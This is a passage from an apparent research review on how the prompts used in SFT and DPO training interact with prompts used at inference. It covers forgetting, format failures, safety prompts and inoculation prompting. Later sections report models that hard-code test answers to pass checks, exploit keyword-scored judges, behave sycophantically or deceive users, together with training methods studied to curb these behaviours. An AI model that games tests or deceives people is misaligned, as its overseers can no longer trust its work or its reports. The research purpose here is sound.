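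Tang attributes the first failure to the mismatch between the prompts. That is plausible, but between the two versions Tang also rebuilt the planning guide from records of successful conversations and changed how the system scores possible tool calls. The 0.355 comes from one of 16 DPO configurations, and all 161 preference pairs came from the agent's own attempts at tasks in the same benchmark. A cleaner test would be to retrain the second version with only the guide removed from the training prompts.

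### Templates and formats in supervised fine-tuning

Researchers have studied training prompts for longer under SFT than under DPO. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for a task in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some described the task properly. Others described a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes. Some added no text.

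Webson and Pavlick found that, with 4 to 256 training examples, models trained with irrelevant templates learned as fast as those trained with proper instructions. Results with misleading templates varied by model, and templates with no added text did far worse. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", mattered more than the meaning of the instruction. The researchers repeated each experiment with four random seeds. They also found the same pattern in GPT-3, although they gave it the examples in its prompt and did not fine-tune it. With all 2,490 training examples, one of the smaller models reached about the same accuracy whether or not it had trained with a template, so more data seems to reduce the template's effect on the trained task.

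A change of format can matter more than a change of wording. In the winter of 2023–24, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to choose chess moves. Before fine-tuning, small edits to the system prompt greatly changed how often the model made illegal moves. Fine-tuning removed most of these differences. But models given the game so far as a single block of standard notation still made fewer illegal moves than models given the same moves as a series of chat messages, one move per message.

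Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, found that models can learn to follow a nonsense word in the training prompt as readily as a meaningful one. They trained models by SFT on multiple-choice questions in which a note such as "(Reward: 5)" always marked the right option. They trained separate models with the word "Reward", "Score", "Temperature" or the invented word "Florp". When Jia and Wu moved the note to a wrong option, each of these models chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without notes. Adding an instruction to the training prompt to ignore the note made no practical difference, because the note still always marked the right answer.

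Jia and Wu also trained Qwen3-8B by DPO. When they marked a wrong option, the model scored that option's letter highest on 81% of questions with β at 0.05 and on 62% with β at 0.1. A model trained by DPO can therefore learn to depend on text in its training prompts. These runs varied only β, so they don't show whether the choice of word matters under DPO.

### Twenty-one wordings of one instruction

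These SFT experiments all mainly measured performance on the trained task. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined how training affects a model's other abilities. They trained a model by SFT on one task and then on a second, and tested it on both and on a third task it had not been trained on. The tasks came from SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with instructions written by experts.

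The researchers varied only the second task's instruction. They trained 21 models on the same questions and answers, one with the original instruction and one with each of 20 paraphrases of about the same length and meaning. They tested each model on the second task with the instruction it was trained on, and on the other two tasks with those tasks' original instructions.

The 21 models scored almost the same on the second task but differed widely on the others. In one sequence, Llama 2 7B Chat learned to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews and then to summarise Amazon reviews. With the training prompt "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review", its Yelp score was 65% below that of the model trained with the original instruction, and its score on the unseen task was 55% below. With "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review", the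 two scores were 91% and 52% above. The gap between the best and worst wordings was 156 percentage points on the Yelp task and 110 on the unseen one. The scores of Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters also varied much more on the other tasks than on the second task.

Relative changes look large when the original score is low. The Yelp score can't exceed 100, so an increase of 91% means that the original instruction left it at about 52 or less. If it was 20, the two wordings gave 7 and 38. Some of the loss may also come from format, because a model that has just learned to summarise reviews might answer a question about sentiment with a summary. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning mostly changed which of a model's abilities an input brings out and did not erase them.

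It is hard to tell how much of the spread comes from wording rather than chance. Two runs with the same prompt give different models if their random seeds differ. Shi and colleagues averaged two seeds for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and used one for the larger models, but they don't report how much scores varied between models trained with the same wording. The gap between the best and worst of 21 models also exaggerates noise. If wording had no effect and the scores followed a normal distribution, the expected gap would still be nearly four standard deviations.

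Shi and colleagues offer evidence that the differences are systematic. They extended the experiment to 120 sequences, using 15 pairs of training tasks with up to eight unseen tasks each, and compared the 21 models' scores across the tasks other than the one just trained. The correlations were mostly positive, often as high as 0.6, so a wording that preserved one ability tended to help with others. They infer that some wordings are better in general. But a lucky training run could also preserve several abilities at once, which would produce the same correlations even if wording didn't matter.

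### Choosing the wording with the lowest loss

Better evidence comes from measurements that Shi and colleagues made before training on the second task. For each wording, they recorded ten quantities, including its length and readability, the model's score with it and the model's loss on the correct answers. The loss predicted the later results best. For an instruction P it is

L(P) = average of −log π(y | P, q)

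where q is a question from the training data and y its correct answer. Wordings with a lower loss tended to leave the model better at other tasks. With Llama 2 7B Chat, the average correlation was never negative for any of the 15 training pairs. Lucky runs can't easily explain this, because the loss was fixed before training began.

State-Adaptive Prompt Optimization (SAPO) is a method based on this finding. Before each new task, a language model writes 20 paraphrases of the instruction. The developer computes the loss for each paraphrase on a sample of the training data, trains with the one that has the lowest loss, and keeps the same wording when testing the task. This selection step added about 15 minutes to training runs of two to three hours. The gains were inconsistent with only ten paraphrases and levelled off with more than 20.

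Shi and colleagues added SAPO to four existing methods for training a model on several tasks in turn. The average score over all the tasks rose in 71 of the 72 comparisons they report. In the 48 comparisons of the main experiment, the gain averaged 1.4 points and ranged from 0.2 to 4.9. That is worthwhile for a step that uses so few resources, but much smaller than a gap of 156% would lead you to expect.

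In the reverse test, training with the highest-loss wording lowered the average score in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. The lowest-loss wording therefore scored 1.2 to 3.0 points higher than the highest-loss one. The consistency across comparisons suggests a real effect, although there is no direct measure of the noise between seeds.

Their explanation is that a low-loss instruction already gives the model most of what it needs for the task, so training changes the model less and interferes less with its other abilities. To test this, they compared gradients for four wordings in Llama 2 7B Chat. The lower a wording's loss, the closer the new task's gradient was in direction to the gradients for the other tasks, so a training step that improves one task is less likely to harm another. With only four wordings and one model, this is supporting evidence at best.

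### Would the same rule work for DPO?

A developer can't apply the rule to the DPO loss itself, which starts at about 0.69 for every pair and every wording. The developer would have to compare something else, such as the log-probability of the chosen answer or the reference margin. These can lead to different choices, as in this invented example for the planet question:

| Wording | Log-probability of chosen answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Reference margin | DPO loss before training |
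|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −20 | −18 | −2 | 0.69 |
| Second | −14 | −11 | −3 | 0.69 |

A developer following Shi and colleagues' rule would select the second wording, because it makes the chosen answer more probable. But it increases the rejected answer's probability even more, so a developer who wanted the highest reference margin would select the first.

The log-probability of the chosen answer may be useful under DPO too, for two reasons. In both DPO and SFT, tokens that the model already expects contribute little to the gradient, so a wording that suits the answers should require smaller changes to the model. Zhang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Pan and colleagues that an online form of DPO, in which the model generates new answers during training, reduces to SFT on the chosen answers. A rule for SFT would have a good chance of carrying over to that setting.

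The case for preferring wordings with lower SFT loss is weaker in ordinary DPO, because the gradient depends on the difference between two answers. If both answers open with the same sentence, its effects on the gradient cancel exactly. A wording that makes only this sentence more probable would lower the SFT loss without reducing what DPO has to change.

The reference margin avoids this problem because the shared sentence cancels there too. A higher margin also gives the chosen answer better starting odds, which DPO then multiplies. But a large margin does not guarantee a good model. Among Tang's 16 configurations, models lost much of their earlier knowledge when the chosen answers became less probable than under the reference model, even though these models had larger margins between chosen and rejected answers. Tang measured these margins after training had begun, so the result is only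 a reason not to rely on the margin alone.

The benefit may also be smaller under DPO, because there may be less forgetting to prevent. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments with two models, SFT on translated data lowered average scores by up to 11.3 points, while DPO never lowered them by more than 1.3. Part of this difference could come from the learning rate, which was 40 times higher for SFT.

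The existing DPO experiments don't distinguish between the two measures. A prompt in the chosen answer's language probably raises both that answer's probability and the reference margin, as does a role-play request when the chosen answer is in pirate speech. To separate the measures, researchers would need to train a model by DPO with each of several wordings that rank differently on the two, such as those in the table.

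## Does a different prompt at inference shift the trained model's accuracy again?

Changing the inference prompt often changes a model's accuracy, whichever prompt it was trained with. This matters for choosing a training prompt only if the size of the change depends on the training prompt. Prompt interaction measures this dependence, and estimating it requires all four combinations of two training prompts and two inference prompts.

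Suppose that a developer trains two copies of a model by DPO on the same preference pairs. One copy trains with "Think step by step, then choose a letter" around every question and the other with "Reply with one letter only". Both then take the same test twice, once with each prompt. These accuracies are invented:

| | Tested with step-by-step prompt | Tested with one-letter prompt |
|---|---|---|
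| Trained with step-by-step prompt | A₁₁ = 78% | A₁₂ = 60% |
| Trained with one-letter prompt | A₂₁ = 70% | A₂₂ = 68% |

The first subscript stands for the training prompt and the second for the inference prompt. The prompt interaction is

A₁₁ − A₁₂ − A₂₁ + A₂₂ = 78 − 60 − 70 + 68 = +16 points

The interaction is easier to interpret with its terms grouped as (A₁₁ − A₁₂) − (A₂₁ − A₂₂). The model trained with the step-by-step prompt scores 18 points higher with that prompt at inference than with the one-letter prompt. The other model scores only 2 points higher, so the interaction is 16 points. If the interaction were zero, changing the inference prompt would change both models' accuracy by the same amount.

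In this example, the better training prompt depends on how people will use the model. If they let it reason, training with the step-by-step prompt gives 78% accuracy instead of 70%. If they need a single-letter answer for their software, training with the one-letter prompt gives 68% instead of 60%. A smaller interaction might not change the ranking. If A₁₂ were 70% instead of 60%, the interaction would still be positive, at +6, but the step-by-step training prompt would be better with both inference prompts.

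DPO's gradient gives a reason to expect a positive interaction early in training. Take one preference pair, and write g₁ and g₂ for the gradients of its margin under the two prompts. By the earlier approximation for spill-over between wordings, a first step of size η under prompt 1 changes the margin by (ηβ/2) g₁·g₁ under prompt 1 and by (ηβ/2) g₁·g₂ under prompt 2. If the four margins take the place of the four accuracies in the formula, the reference margins cancel and leave

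(ηβ/2)(g₁·g₁ − 2g₁·g₂ + g₂·g₂) = (ηβ/2)‖g₁ − g₂‖²

This is never negative, and it is zero only if both wordings give the same gradient. Matching prompts therefore have an advantage at first on the pair used for training. The result doesn't extend directly to accuracy, because a test uses new questions and a model's answer changes only when a margin crosses zero.

### Additive, redundant and reversed effects

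Many experiments compare a trained model with an untrained one instead of comparing two training prompts. In those experiments, the same subtraction shows how training as a whole changes the effect of an inference prompt.

Suppose an instruction to check the answer raises accuracy by 6 points before training. If it still adds 6 points afterwards, the gains from the instruction and from training are additive, and the developer can consider them separately. If it adds nothing, it has become redundant, perhaps because the model now checks its answers anyway. If it lowers accuracy by 6 points, training has reversed its effect, and a prompt tuned on the original model will make the trained one less accurate. An instruction can also become more useful after training.

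Redundancy between prompting and fine-tuning can be hard to establish. In *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), fine-tuning on chemistry raised the share of chemically valid outputs from 15.7% to 72.1% with a basic prompt, and from 50.3% to 97.4% with an optimised one. The optimised prompt therefore added 34.6 percentage points before fine-tuning and 25.3 after it. The paper concludes that the benefits of prompting and fine-tuning partly overlap, but a model that already scores 72.1% can't gain more than 27.9 points. The optimised prompt's effect on the odds of a valid output grew, from a 5.4-fold increase before fine-tuning to a 14.5-fold increase after it.

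A reversal is more clear-cut, because a gain that becomes a loss does so on either scale. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on writing Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Switching from a plain prompt to one that imposed a fixed structure on the task's inputs and outputs raised the share of attempts that solved the task from 41.1% to 48.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and from 61.5% to 64.9% for its code-specialised version. For VeriThoughts-7B, a model fine-tuned for Verilog, the same switch lowered the share from 76.4%, the highest of the three, to 43.3%, the lowest.

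On a second benchmark, the structured prompt lowered both models' scores, VeriThoughts-7B's from 42.5% to 21.5% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 20.7% to 19.2%. VeriThoughts-7B, the specialist, lost much more but still scored higher than the general model.

Collini and colleagues suspect that the VeriThoughts models overfitted to a rigid training format. They list the models as trained with SFT alone but describe them in the discussion as trained with reinforcement learning, and neither method is DPO. Specialising in Verilog doesn't always have this effect, since VeriReason-7B, trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, improved from 59.1% to 66.2% on the first benchmark with the structured prompt.

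### Tülu 3 before and after DPO

The most relevant measurements for DPO itself come from *DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2027), a benchmark that appeared in November 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference. *DoubtBench* tests whether expressions of self-doubt in a prompt improve accuracy, or whether the improvement comes from the instructions to check that often accompany them.

The benchmark has 6,400 computer-generated puzzles with exact answers, such as keeping track of changes to a list or planning a route. Each model answers every puzzle under five sets of instructions:

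- a neutral opening about being a helpful assistant
- the same opening with a statement of self-doubt
- the opening with an instruction to check the answer
- the opening with both additions
- the opening with the checking instruction and a ban on visible intermediate steps

Each puzzle also comes in two forms, one with a minimal request and one with a request to show the steps. This makes ten answers per puzzle. The puzzles are the same for every instruction, so a difference between instructions can't come from some puzzles being harder than others.

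Two of the six models are successive stages of Tülu 3 8B, one after SFT and the other after DPO. With neutral instructions, accuracy was 2.78 points higher after DPO. The checking instruction changed accuracy by −0.12 points after SFT and by +1.79 points after DPO. Compared with checking alone, the ban on visible steps raised accuracy by 1.32 points after SFT but lowered it by 3.74 points after DPO.

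Adding these effects to the neutral scores gives the accuracy under each set of instructions:

| Instructions | After SFT | After DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 13.5% | 16.3% | +2.8 |
| Checking | 13.4% | 18.1% | +4.7 |
| Checking, without visible steps | 14.7% | 14.4% | −0.4 |

DPO appears to have improved the model by nearly 5 points when the prompt includes the checking instruction, but not at all when the prompt bans visible steps. A tester who used only one of these prompts would be misled about DPO's effect.

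One possible explanation is that the model relied more on written working after DPO. Some models clearly rely on it. Under the minimal request, the ban lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by about 40 points and shortened its answers by roughly 175 tokens. Another possibility is that DPO changed how the model handles conflicting instructions. In half of the tests with the ban, the puzzle text included a conflicting request for visible steps.

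The self-doubt results changed less. Adding self-doubt to the checking instruction raised accuracy by an average of 1.04 points after SFT and 1.51 after DPO, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gain rose from 1.13 to 2.52 points under the minimal request but fell from 0.95 to 0.50 when the puzzle asked for steps. Differences this small are unreliable, because the estimated effect of self-doubt typically shifted by about 1.5 points when Ahuja and colleagues presented 330 of the puzzles in two other forms.

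The researchers warn that Tülu 3 is a single model lineage, so the comparison can't show what DPO does to models in general. Its low scores also limit the comparison, because a model that fails five puzzles in six may respond to instructions differently from one that solves most of them. Still, the effect of banning visible steps changed by 5 points, which is large compared with the gain from DPO itself.

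### Answer-only instructions in CantoneseLLM v2

DPO can also make a model follow an instruction less often. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes adapting two Qwen3 models to Cantonese through several stages of training. The benchmark's system prompt included an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. The share of answers that were only a letter fell from 99% before SFT to 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO.

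The researchers traced the fall after DPO to how they chose preference pairs. They had turned to DPO because SFT had damaged the models' reasoning, and the smaller model left its reasoning section empty in 64.5% of sampled answers. To build the pairs, they sampled four answers to each of 60,850 prompts and ranked them by a score that combined a judge model's ratings, the language of the reasoning, and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. The score did not reward following format instructions. They also required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one.

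The emphasis on length came from the selection rule, not from the judge's ratings. The researchers generated half of the candidate answers with an extra instruction to be extremely detailed. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judge rated these lower on average than candidates from the plain prompt: 3.53 against 3.78 for the larger model, and 2.79 against 3.25 for the smaller.

The preference for longer answers carried over to a benchmark prompt with the opposite instruction. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in how models respond to features of a text in the prompt, such as its word overlap with the question. SFT produced the same sensitivities in four models. DPO reduced some and increased others, broadly in line with how the chosen and rejected answers in its training data differed on each feature. A consistent difference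 between chosen and rejected answers, even an unintended one, can therefore change how the model responds to later prompts.

### Format failures that look like wrong answers

The drop in bare-letter answers can lower scores because the parser in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, which extracts the answer from each reply, looks for the option at the start. Suppose a model answers the planet question with "A planet closer to the Sun has a shorter year, so the answer is (B)". A parser that takes the first capital letter records (A), and one that accepts only a bare letter records no answer, so both mark a correct reply as wrong. A reply that opens with "(B), because Mercury is closest to the Sun" also breaks the instruction but can still score. Compliance and measured accuracy can therefore fall by very different amounts.

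On the benchmark's 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.29% (75 correct) to 77.38% (65 correct). Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to 29 replies that didn't begin with an option letter. Only 55 replies did, so at least ten of the 29 must have been scored as correct. The parser evidently didn't reject every reply that began with something else, and the totals don't show how many of the lost marks were for correct answers that appeared later in the reply.

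Despite the drop in compliance, average scores across the whole benchmark rose after DPO, from 49.0 to 59.2 for the smaller model and from 61.9 to 64.2 for the larger one. DPO had reduced another problem with the output, as the share of the larger model's replies that hit the length limit fell from 24.9% to 12.5%. The researchers believe the scores still underestimate the models by an unknown amount.

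An inference prompt can cause such failures without any training. When Collini and colleagues prompted models to rewrite the hardware specification before writing code, GPT-5 mini's score dropped from 92.5% to 51.4% because the model added test code that made the evaluation fail. After the researchers removed that code, the score was in line with the other results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes a case where a prompt prevented failures instead. Phi-3.5-mini had to label comments "True" or "False", and without a system prompt or worked examples, nearly all its replies were in the wrong format. A system prompt that allowed only those two words made compliance almost perfect.

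Strict answer parsing can make the training and inference prompts appear to interact. If one training prompt leads to long answers and another to short ones, a strict parser may score the second model higher when the inference prompt asks for one letter, even when both models have the same knowledge. The difference matters to a user whose software needs a single letter, but it shouldn't count as a difference in knowledge.

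### Models that need less prompting after training

Other experiments suggest that training can make the inference prompt less important. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to use software tools without exceeding the authority a task requires. They used Dr. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, rather than SFT or DPO. During training, the model received a long prompt that described its environment and reminded it to limit its use of authority.

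The researchers then tested the original and trained models with shorter prompts. They measured safe success, which means the model completes the task without using more authority than necessary.

| Inference prompt | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 61.65% | 97.63% |
| Without the wording about authority | 60.92% | 97.63% |
| One line | 57.95% | 97.39% |

Cutting the prompt to one line lowered the original model's accuracy by 3.70 points and the trained model's by only 0.24. Tu and Tu conclude that, in this environment, the trained behaviour doesn't depend much on the wording of the prompt.

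The trained model had little room to vary, though, because it rarely failed. Each percentage comes from 1,648 attempts, so the original model's failures rose from about 632 to 693 and the trained model's from about 39 to 43. Both increases are roughly 10%, so by this measure the short prompt was about as harmful after training as before. The share of attempts in which the trained model completed the task but exceeded its authority doubled, from 0.73% to 1.46%. The researchers had also picked this model as the best of three training runs on the same tasks.

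The result was different on ToolPrivBench, an outside benchmark that tests whether an agent uses a more powerful tool than it needs, including after a weaker one temporarily fails. With the default prompt, the original model used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 45.2% of scenarios and the trained model in 45.0%. Adding an instruction about limiting authority lowered these rates by 4.0 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. After further training on tasks that partly resembled the benchmark, the same instruction lowered the rate by 11.4 points. Training therefore made the instruction more useful on ToolPrivBench, although it had made it nearly redundant in the familiar environment. A test with only the default prompt would have missed the first round of training's benefit on this benchmark.

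Merrill and Srivastava (2025) found in *Point of Order* that SFT similarly reduced the need for prompting in models trained to imitate participants in public meetings. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-OSS-120B with QLoRA, a memory-saving method. The full system prompt described the speaker, gave examples and statistics of the person's speech, and listed the meeting's topics and participants. They compared six versions of this prompt, including some with parts missing and one with no text.

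For models that had not been fine-tuned, removing the speaker's description or the whole system prompt made the imitations much less convincing. Fine-tuned models depended less on the prompt and often did better with a short one. This may be because their training examples contained earlier dialogue followed by the speaker's next turn, so a short system prompt was closer to the training data. The measures assessed likeness to the speaker rather than correct answers, such as how often a classifier labelled a generated line as the real speaker's.

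A model may also need less prompting because its skill transfers to new wordings. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning 12 models to produce random numbers that follow a requested distribution. Every training prompt used the same template, and the tests used that template and three variations, including one that added an irrelevant sentence about the weather and one that put the request in JSON. For all 12 models, the worst result after fine-tuning was better than the best result before it. Scores also varied less across the four versions after fine-tuning, though the smallest Qwen models had trouble with JSON.

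Changing the prompt at inference can affect fine-tuned models differently, even within one experiment. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), fine-tuned models often improved slightly with prompts they hadn't been trained on, but the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Nano became less accurate.

### The missing combinations

None of these experiments measures prompt interaction as the formula defines it, because none tests two training prompts with the same two inference prompts.

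| Study | Training method | Training comparison | Inference prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | DPO after SFT | Before and after DPO | Ten combinations |
| Cheng and colleagues | SFT, then DPO | Successive stages | One benchmark prompt |
| Tu and Tu | Reinforcement learning | Before and after training | Three lengths of prompt |
| Merrill and Srivastava | SFT | With and without fine-tuning | Six system prompts |
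| Collini and colleagues | SFT, in some cases with reinforcement learning | General and specialised models | Ten combinations |

Testing one trained model with several inference prompts fills only one row of the two-by-two table. In the invented example, the model trained with the step-by-step prompt loses 18 points when users switch to the one-letter prompt. The training prompt could have caused that loss, or the one-letter prompt could be harder for any model. Testing the untrained model helps because it shows how hard each prompt was before training, but it can't show what training with the other prompt would have done. The studies of chemistry, random numbers and innovation have the same gap.

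Shi and colleagues varied the training prompt, fine-tuning models by SFT with 21 wordings of one instruction. But they tested each model on the trained task only with the wording it had trained on, which gives A₁₁ and A₂₂ but not A₁₂ or A₂₁. Those scores were nearly equal, but the interaction could still be large. If every model scored 75% with its own wording and 50% with any other, the measured scores would all be equal, and the interaction between any two wordings would be +50 points.

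The DPO experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Tang varied the training prompts but kept the test prompts fixed, so they don't show whether changing the test prompt would shift the trained model's accuracy again. Experiments that deliberately train with one prompt and test with another come closer to covering all four combinations of two training prompts and two test prompts.

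## Can it help to train with one prompt and use the model with another?

It is common practice to give a model the same prompt in training and in use, since changing the prompt can make the model worse at its task (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*). Using different prompts on purpose can still help if the training data teach two behaviours and the developer wants only one. If the unwanted behaviour becomes tied to the training prompt, it will appear less often under a different one. The risk is that the wanted behaviour becomes tied to the training prompt too. Researchers have tested this mostly with SFT and reinforcement learning, and very little with DPO.

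### Adding a safety prompt only at inference

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it more willing to help with harmful requests. To study this, Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat by SFT on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They trained with five prompt templates and tested each resulting model with all five. They also sent each model 400 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the responses for harm from 1 to 5.

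Two of the templates were identical except that one began with a safety prompt recommended for Llama 2. The last column gives the share of harmful requests whose response got the worst rating. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over three seeds.

| Training prompt | Inference prompt | Maths accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety | 6.5% | 0.0% |
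| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Plain | Safety | 30.0% | 1.1% |
| Safety | Plain | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| Safety | Safety | 33.5% | 18.1% |

Using the safety prompt in both training and testing gave the most harmful responses in the table. Lyu and colleagues instead recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at inference, which they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". Compared with using the plain prompt throughout, this cut harmful responses from 11.0% to 1.1% and lowered maths accuracy by 3.4 points. A different safety prompt, which puts reminders both before and after the user's request, did better still, with 31.3% accuracy and 0.2% harmful responses. They reason that a model may learn to comply from the fine-tuning data, and that the training template is the most likely to trigger this behaviour.

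Both models were evaluated on both tests, so these figures give the prompt interaction, though for SFT rather than DPO. The interaction is 33.4 − 30.0 − 31.6 + 33.5 = +5.3 points for accuracy and, by the same calculation, +21.2 points for harmful responses. Changing the prompt therefore affected the unwanted behaviour much more than the wanted behaviour, which is why the method works here.

Results with other templates support the usual advice to use the same prompt for training and inference. After training with the template from Alpaca, an early instruction dataset, the model scored 34.0% with that template but only 6.1% with a minimal one. It had scored 15.3% with the minimal template before any fine-tuning, so training with the Alpaca template made its performance with the minimal one worse.

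Lyu and colleagues also found the method effective with Mistral 7B Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two other datasets. Adding examples of refusals to the training data nearly eliminated harmful responses to requests that resembled those examples. It didn't prevent harmful responses to 100 new requests that mixed harmful content with maths problems, but adding the safety prompt only at inference made these less frequent too.

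### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt instead. The developer adds an instruction that requests the unwanted trait to the training examples, and removes it when the model is in use. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, both using SFT. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate it with answers to GSM8K questions that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose that a developer wants a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish:

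1. Add the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, and leave the questions and answers as they are.
2. Fine-tune the model by SFT in the normal way.
3. Remove the system prompt and test the model on ordinary chat requests.

Without the added instruction, GPT-4.1 learned both habits. With the Spanish instruction, it answered in English and still often used capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and used almost no capitals. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, but this didn't happen in a repeat of the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B.

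Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The SFT loss shows how this could work. Suppose a model gives a Spanish opening word a probability of 1% under the plain prompt and 99% under the instruction. The loss on that word is −log 0.01, or 4.6, under the plain prompt and 0.01 under the instruction. With the instruction, the model therefore has almost nothing to learn about Spanish, but the loss on the capitals is as high as before. Shi and colleagues' rule of training with the lowest-loss wording has a similar basis, except that inoculation lowers the loss on one trait instead of on the whole answer.

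In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on this mixture used Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. They also tried inoculation prompts that make sense only to a model that knows an invented fact. These worked only after the model had learned the fact, which suggests that the prompt has to bring out the trait.

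Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to code that passes tests by cheating. Each training prompt described a Python problem and showed one test, which the training answer passed by hard-coding the expected result. For example, one problem was to find the smallest prime divisor of a number. Its test used the number 10, and the answer returned 2 for every input. The inoculation prompts asked for code that would pass only the visible test. After training, a solution counted as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests.

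With two of the four inoculation prompts, Qwen 2 7B wrote correct solutions more often than before fine-tuning, averaged over five training runs, even though the training data contained only cheating answers. When half of the training answers were correct, this happened with all the inoculation prompts. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid code from the cheating answers. Every inoculation prompt also did better than "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", which in this case meant adding a request for a general solution only at inference.

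Inoculation can also raise accuracy by stopping a model from learning a shortcut. Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews on data in which every review that mentioned the ambience was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned the ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

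Small changes to the instruction can matter. In an experiment on sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a wording by testing, before training, how strongly each one brings out the unwanted behaviour. In four settings, the strength of this effect correlated with how well the wording worked as an inoculation, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. But some prompts worked on the coding problems even though none of them made the original Qwen model cheat. Perhaps they made cheating more probable, but not common enough to appear in samples.

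### Generating answers under one prompt and training under another

Both groups started with a fixed set of answers. When a model generates its own training answers, the developer can also vary the prompt used to generate them. In context distillation, the developer generates answers with an extra instruction, then removes it from the training prompt so that the model learns to behave as if the instruction were always there. The attempt to teach Qwen3-30B-A3B to talk like a pirate used DPO in this way.

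Recontextualisation generates answers under one prompt and trains on them under another, and the two prompts can differ in any way. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) uses it when the reward might favour bad behaviour. If the concern is deception, the model might write its answers under "Be honest to the user". The developer scores them as usual, but replaces the instruction with "lie to the user" before computing the loss. Training on an honest answer then teaches the model to be honest even when told to lie, while training on a deceptive answer teaches it to deceive only when the prompt requests it.

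In one experiment, a judge scored answers by an easily exploited measure, such as whether they contained certain keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and the researchers trained it by SFT on the highest-scoring one. When they used the same prompt for generation and training, the model exploited the measure more after training, even if the prompt discouraged this. Generating answers with a prompt that did not encourage exploitation, then training on them with one that did, prevented the increase.

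Whether changing the prompt helps depends on the direction of the change. Azarbal and colleagues report that generating answers under a prompt that encourages misbehaviour, then training on them without that encouragement, strongly induces misbehaviour even if the labels are perfect. This is a form of context distillation, in which the model learns to follow the bad instruction without being given it.

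People who build DPO datasets can make a similar change without thinking of it as an intervention. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of Index SLM, a small language model, used a system prompt to make the SFT model refuse unsafe requests, then used those refusals as the chosen answers for DPO. If a developer leaves such a system prompt out of the training prompt, DPO will teach the model to refuse without it. The model can learn unwanted habits in the same way. Cheng and colleagues generated half of their candidate answers with a request for extreme detail. Training on such answers without the request would make the model give long answers by default.

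Recontextualisation trains the model on answers that disobey the prompt, which can make it worse at following instructions. After three rounds of generating answers and training by SFT on the best ones, Qwen3-8B scored 57.6% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, when trained with a neutral prompt throughout. With recontextualisation, it scored between 55.4% and 55.5%. In a reinforcement-learning experiment on deception, recontextualisation helped when an imperfect lie detector influenced the reward. But with a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training did slightly better, with a deception rate of 4.4% against 6.0%, although standard errors of about 0.8 points make that difference uncertain.

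### The gap between the prompt and the data

Inoculation and recontextualisation both depend on a contrast between what the training prompt requests and what the answer does. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh, in *Research note on window shifting training* (March 2026), measured the effect of this contrast using answer length, which is easy to control. They trained GPT-4.1 with SFT on 500 examples at a time, and varied both the length of the training answers and the length the training prompt requested.

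Averaged over several inference prompts, their results roughly followed a square-root rule:

length after training / length before training ≈ √(length of training answers / length the training prompt elicited before training)

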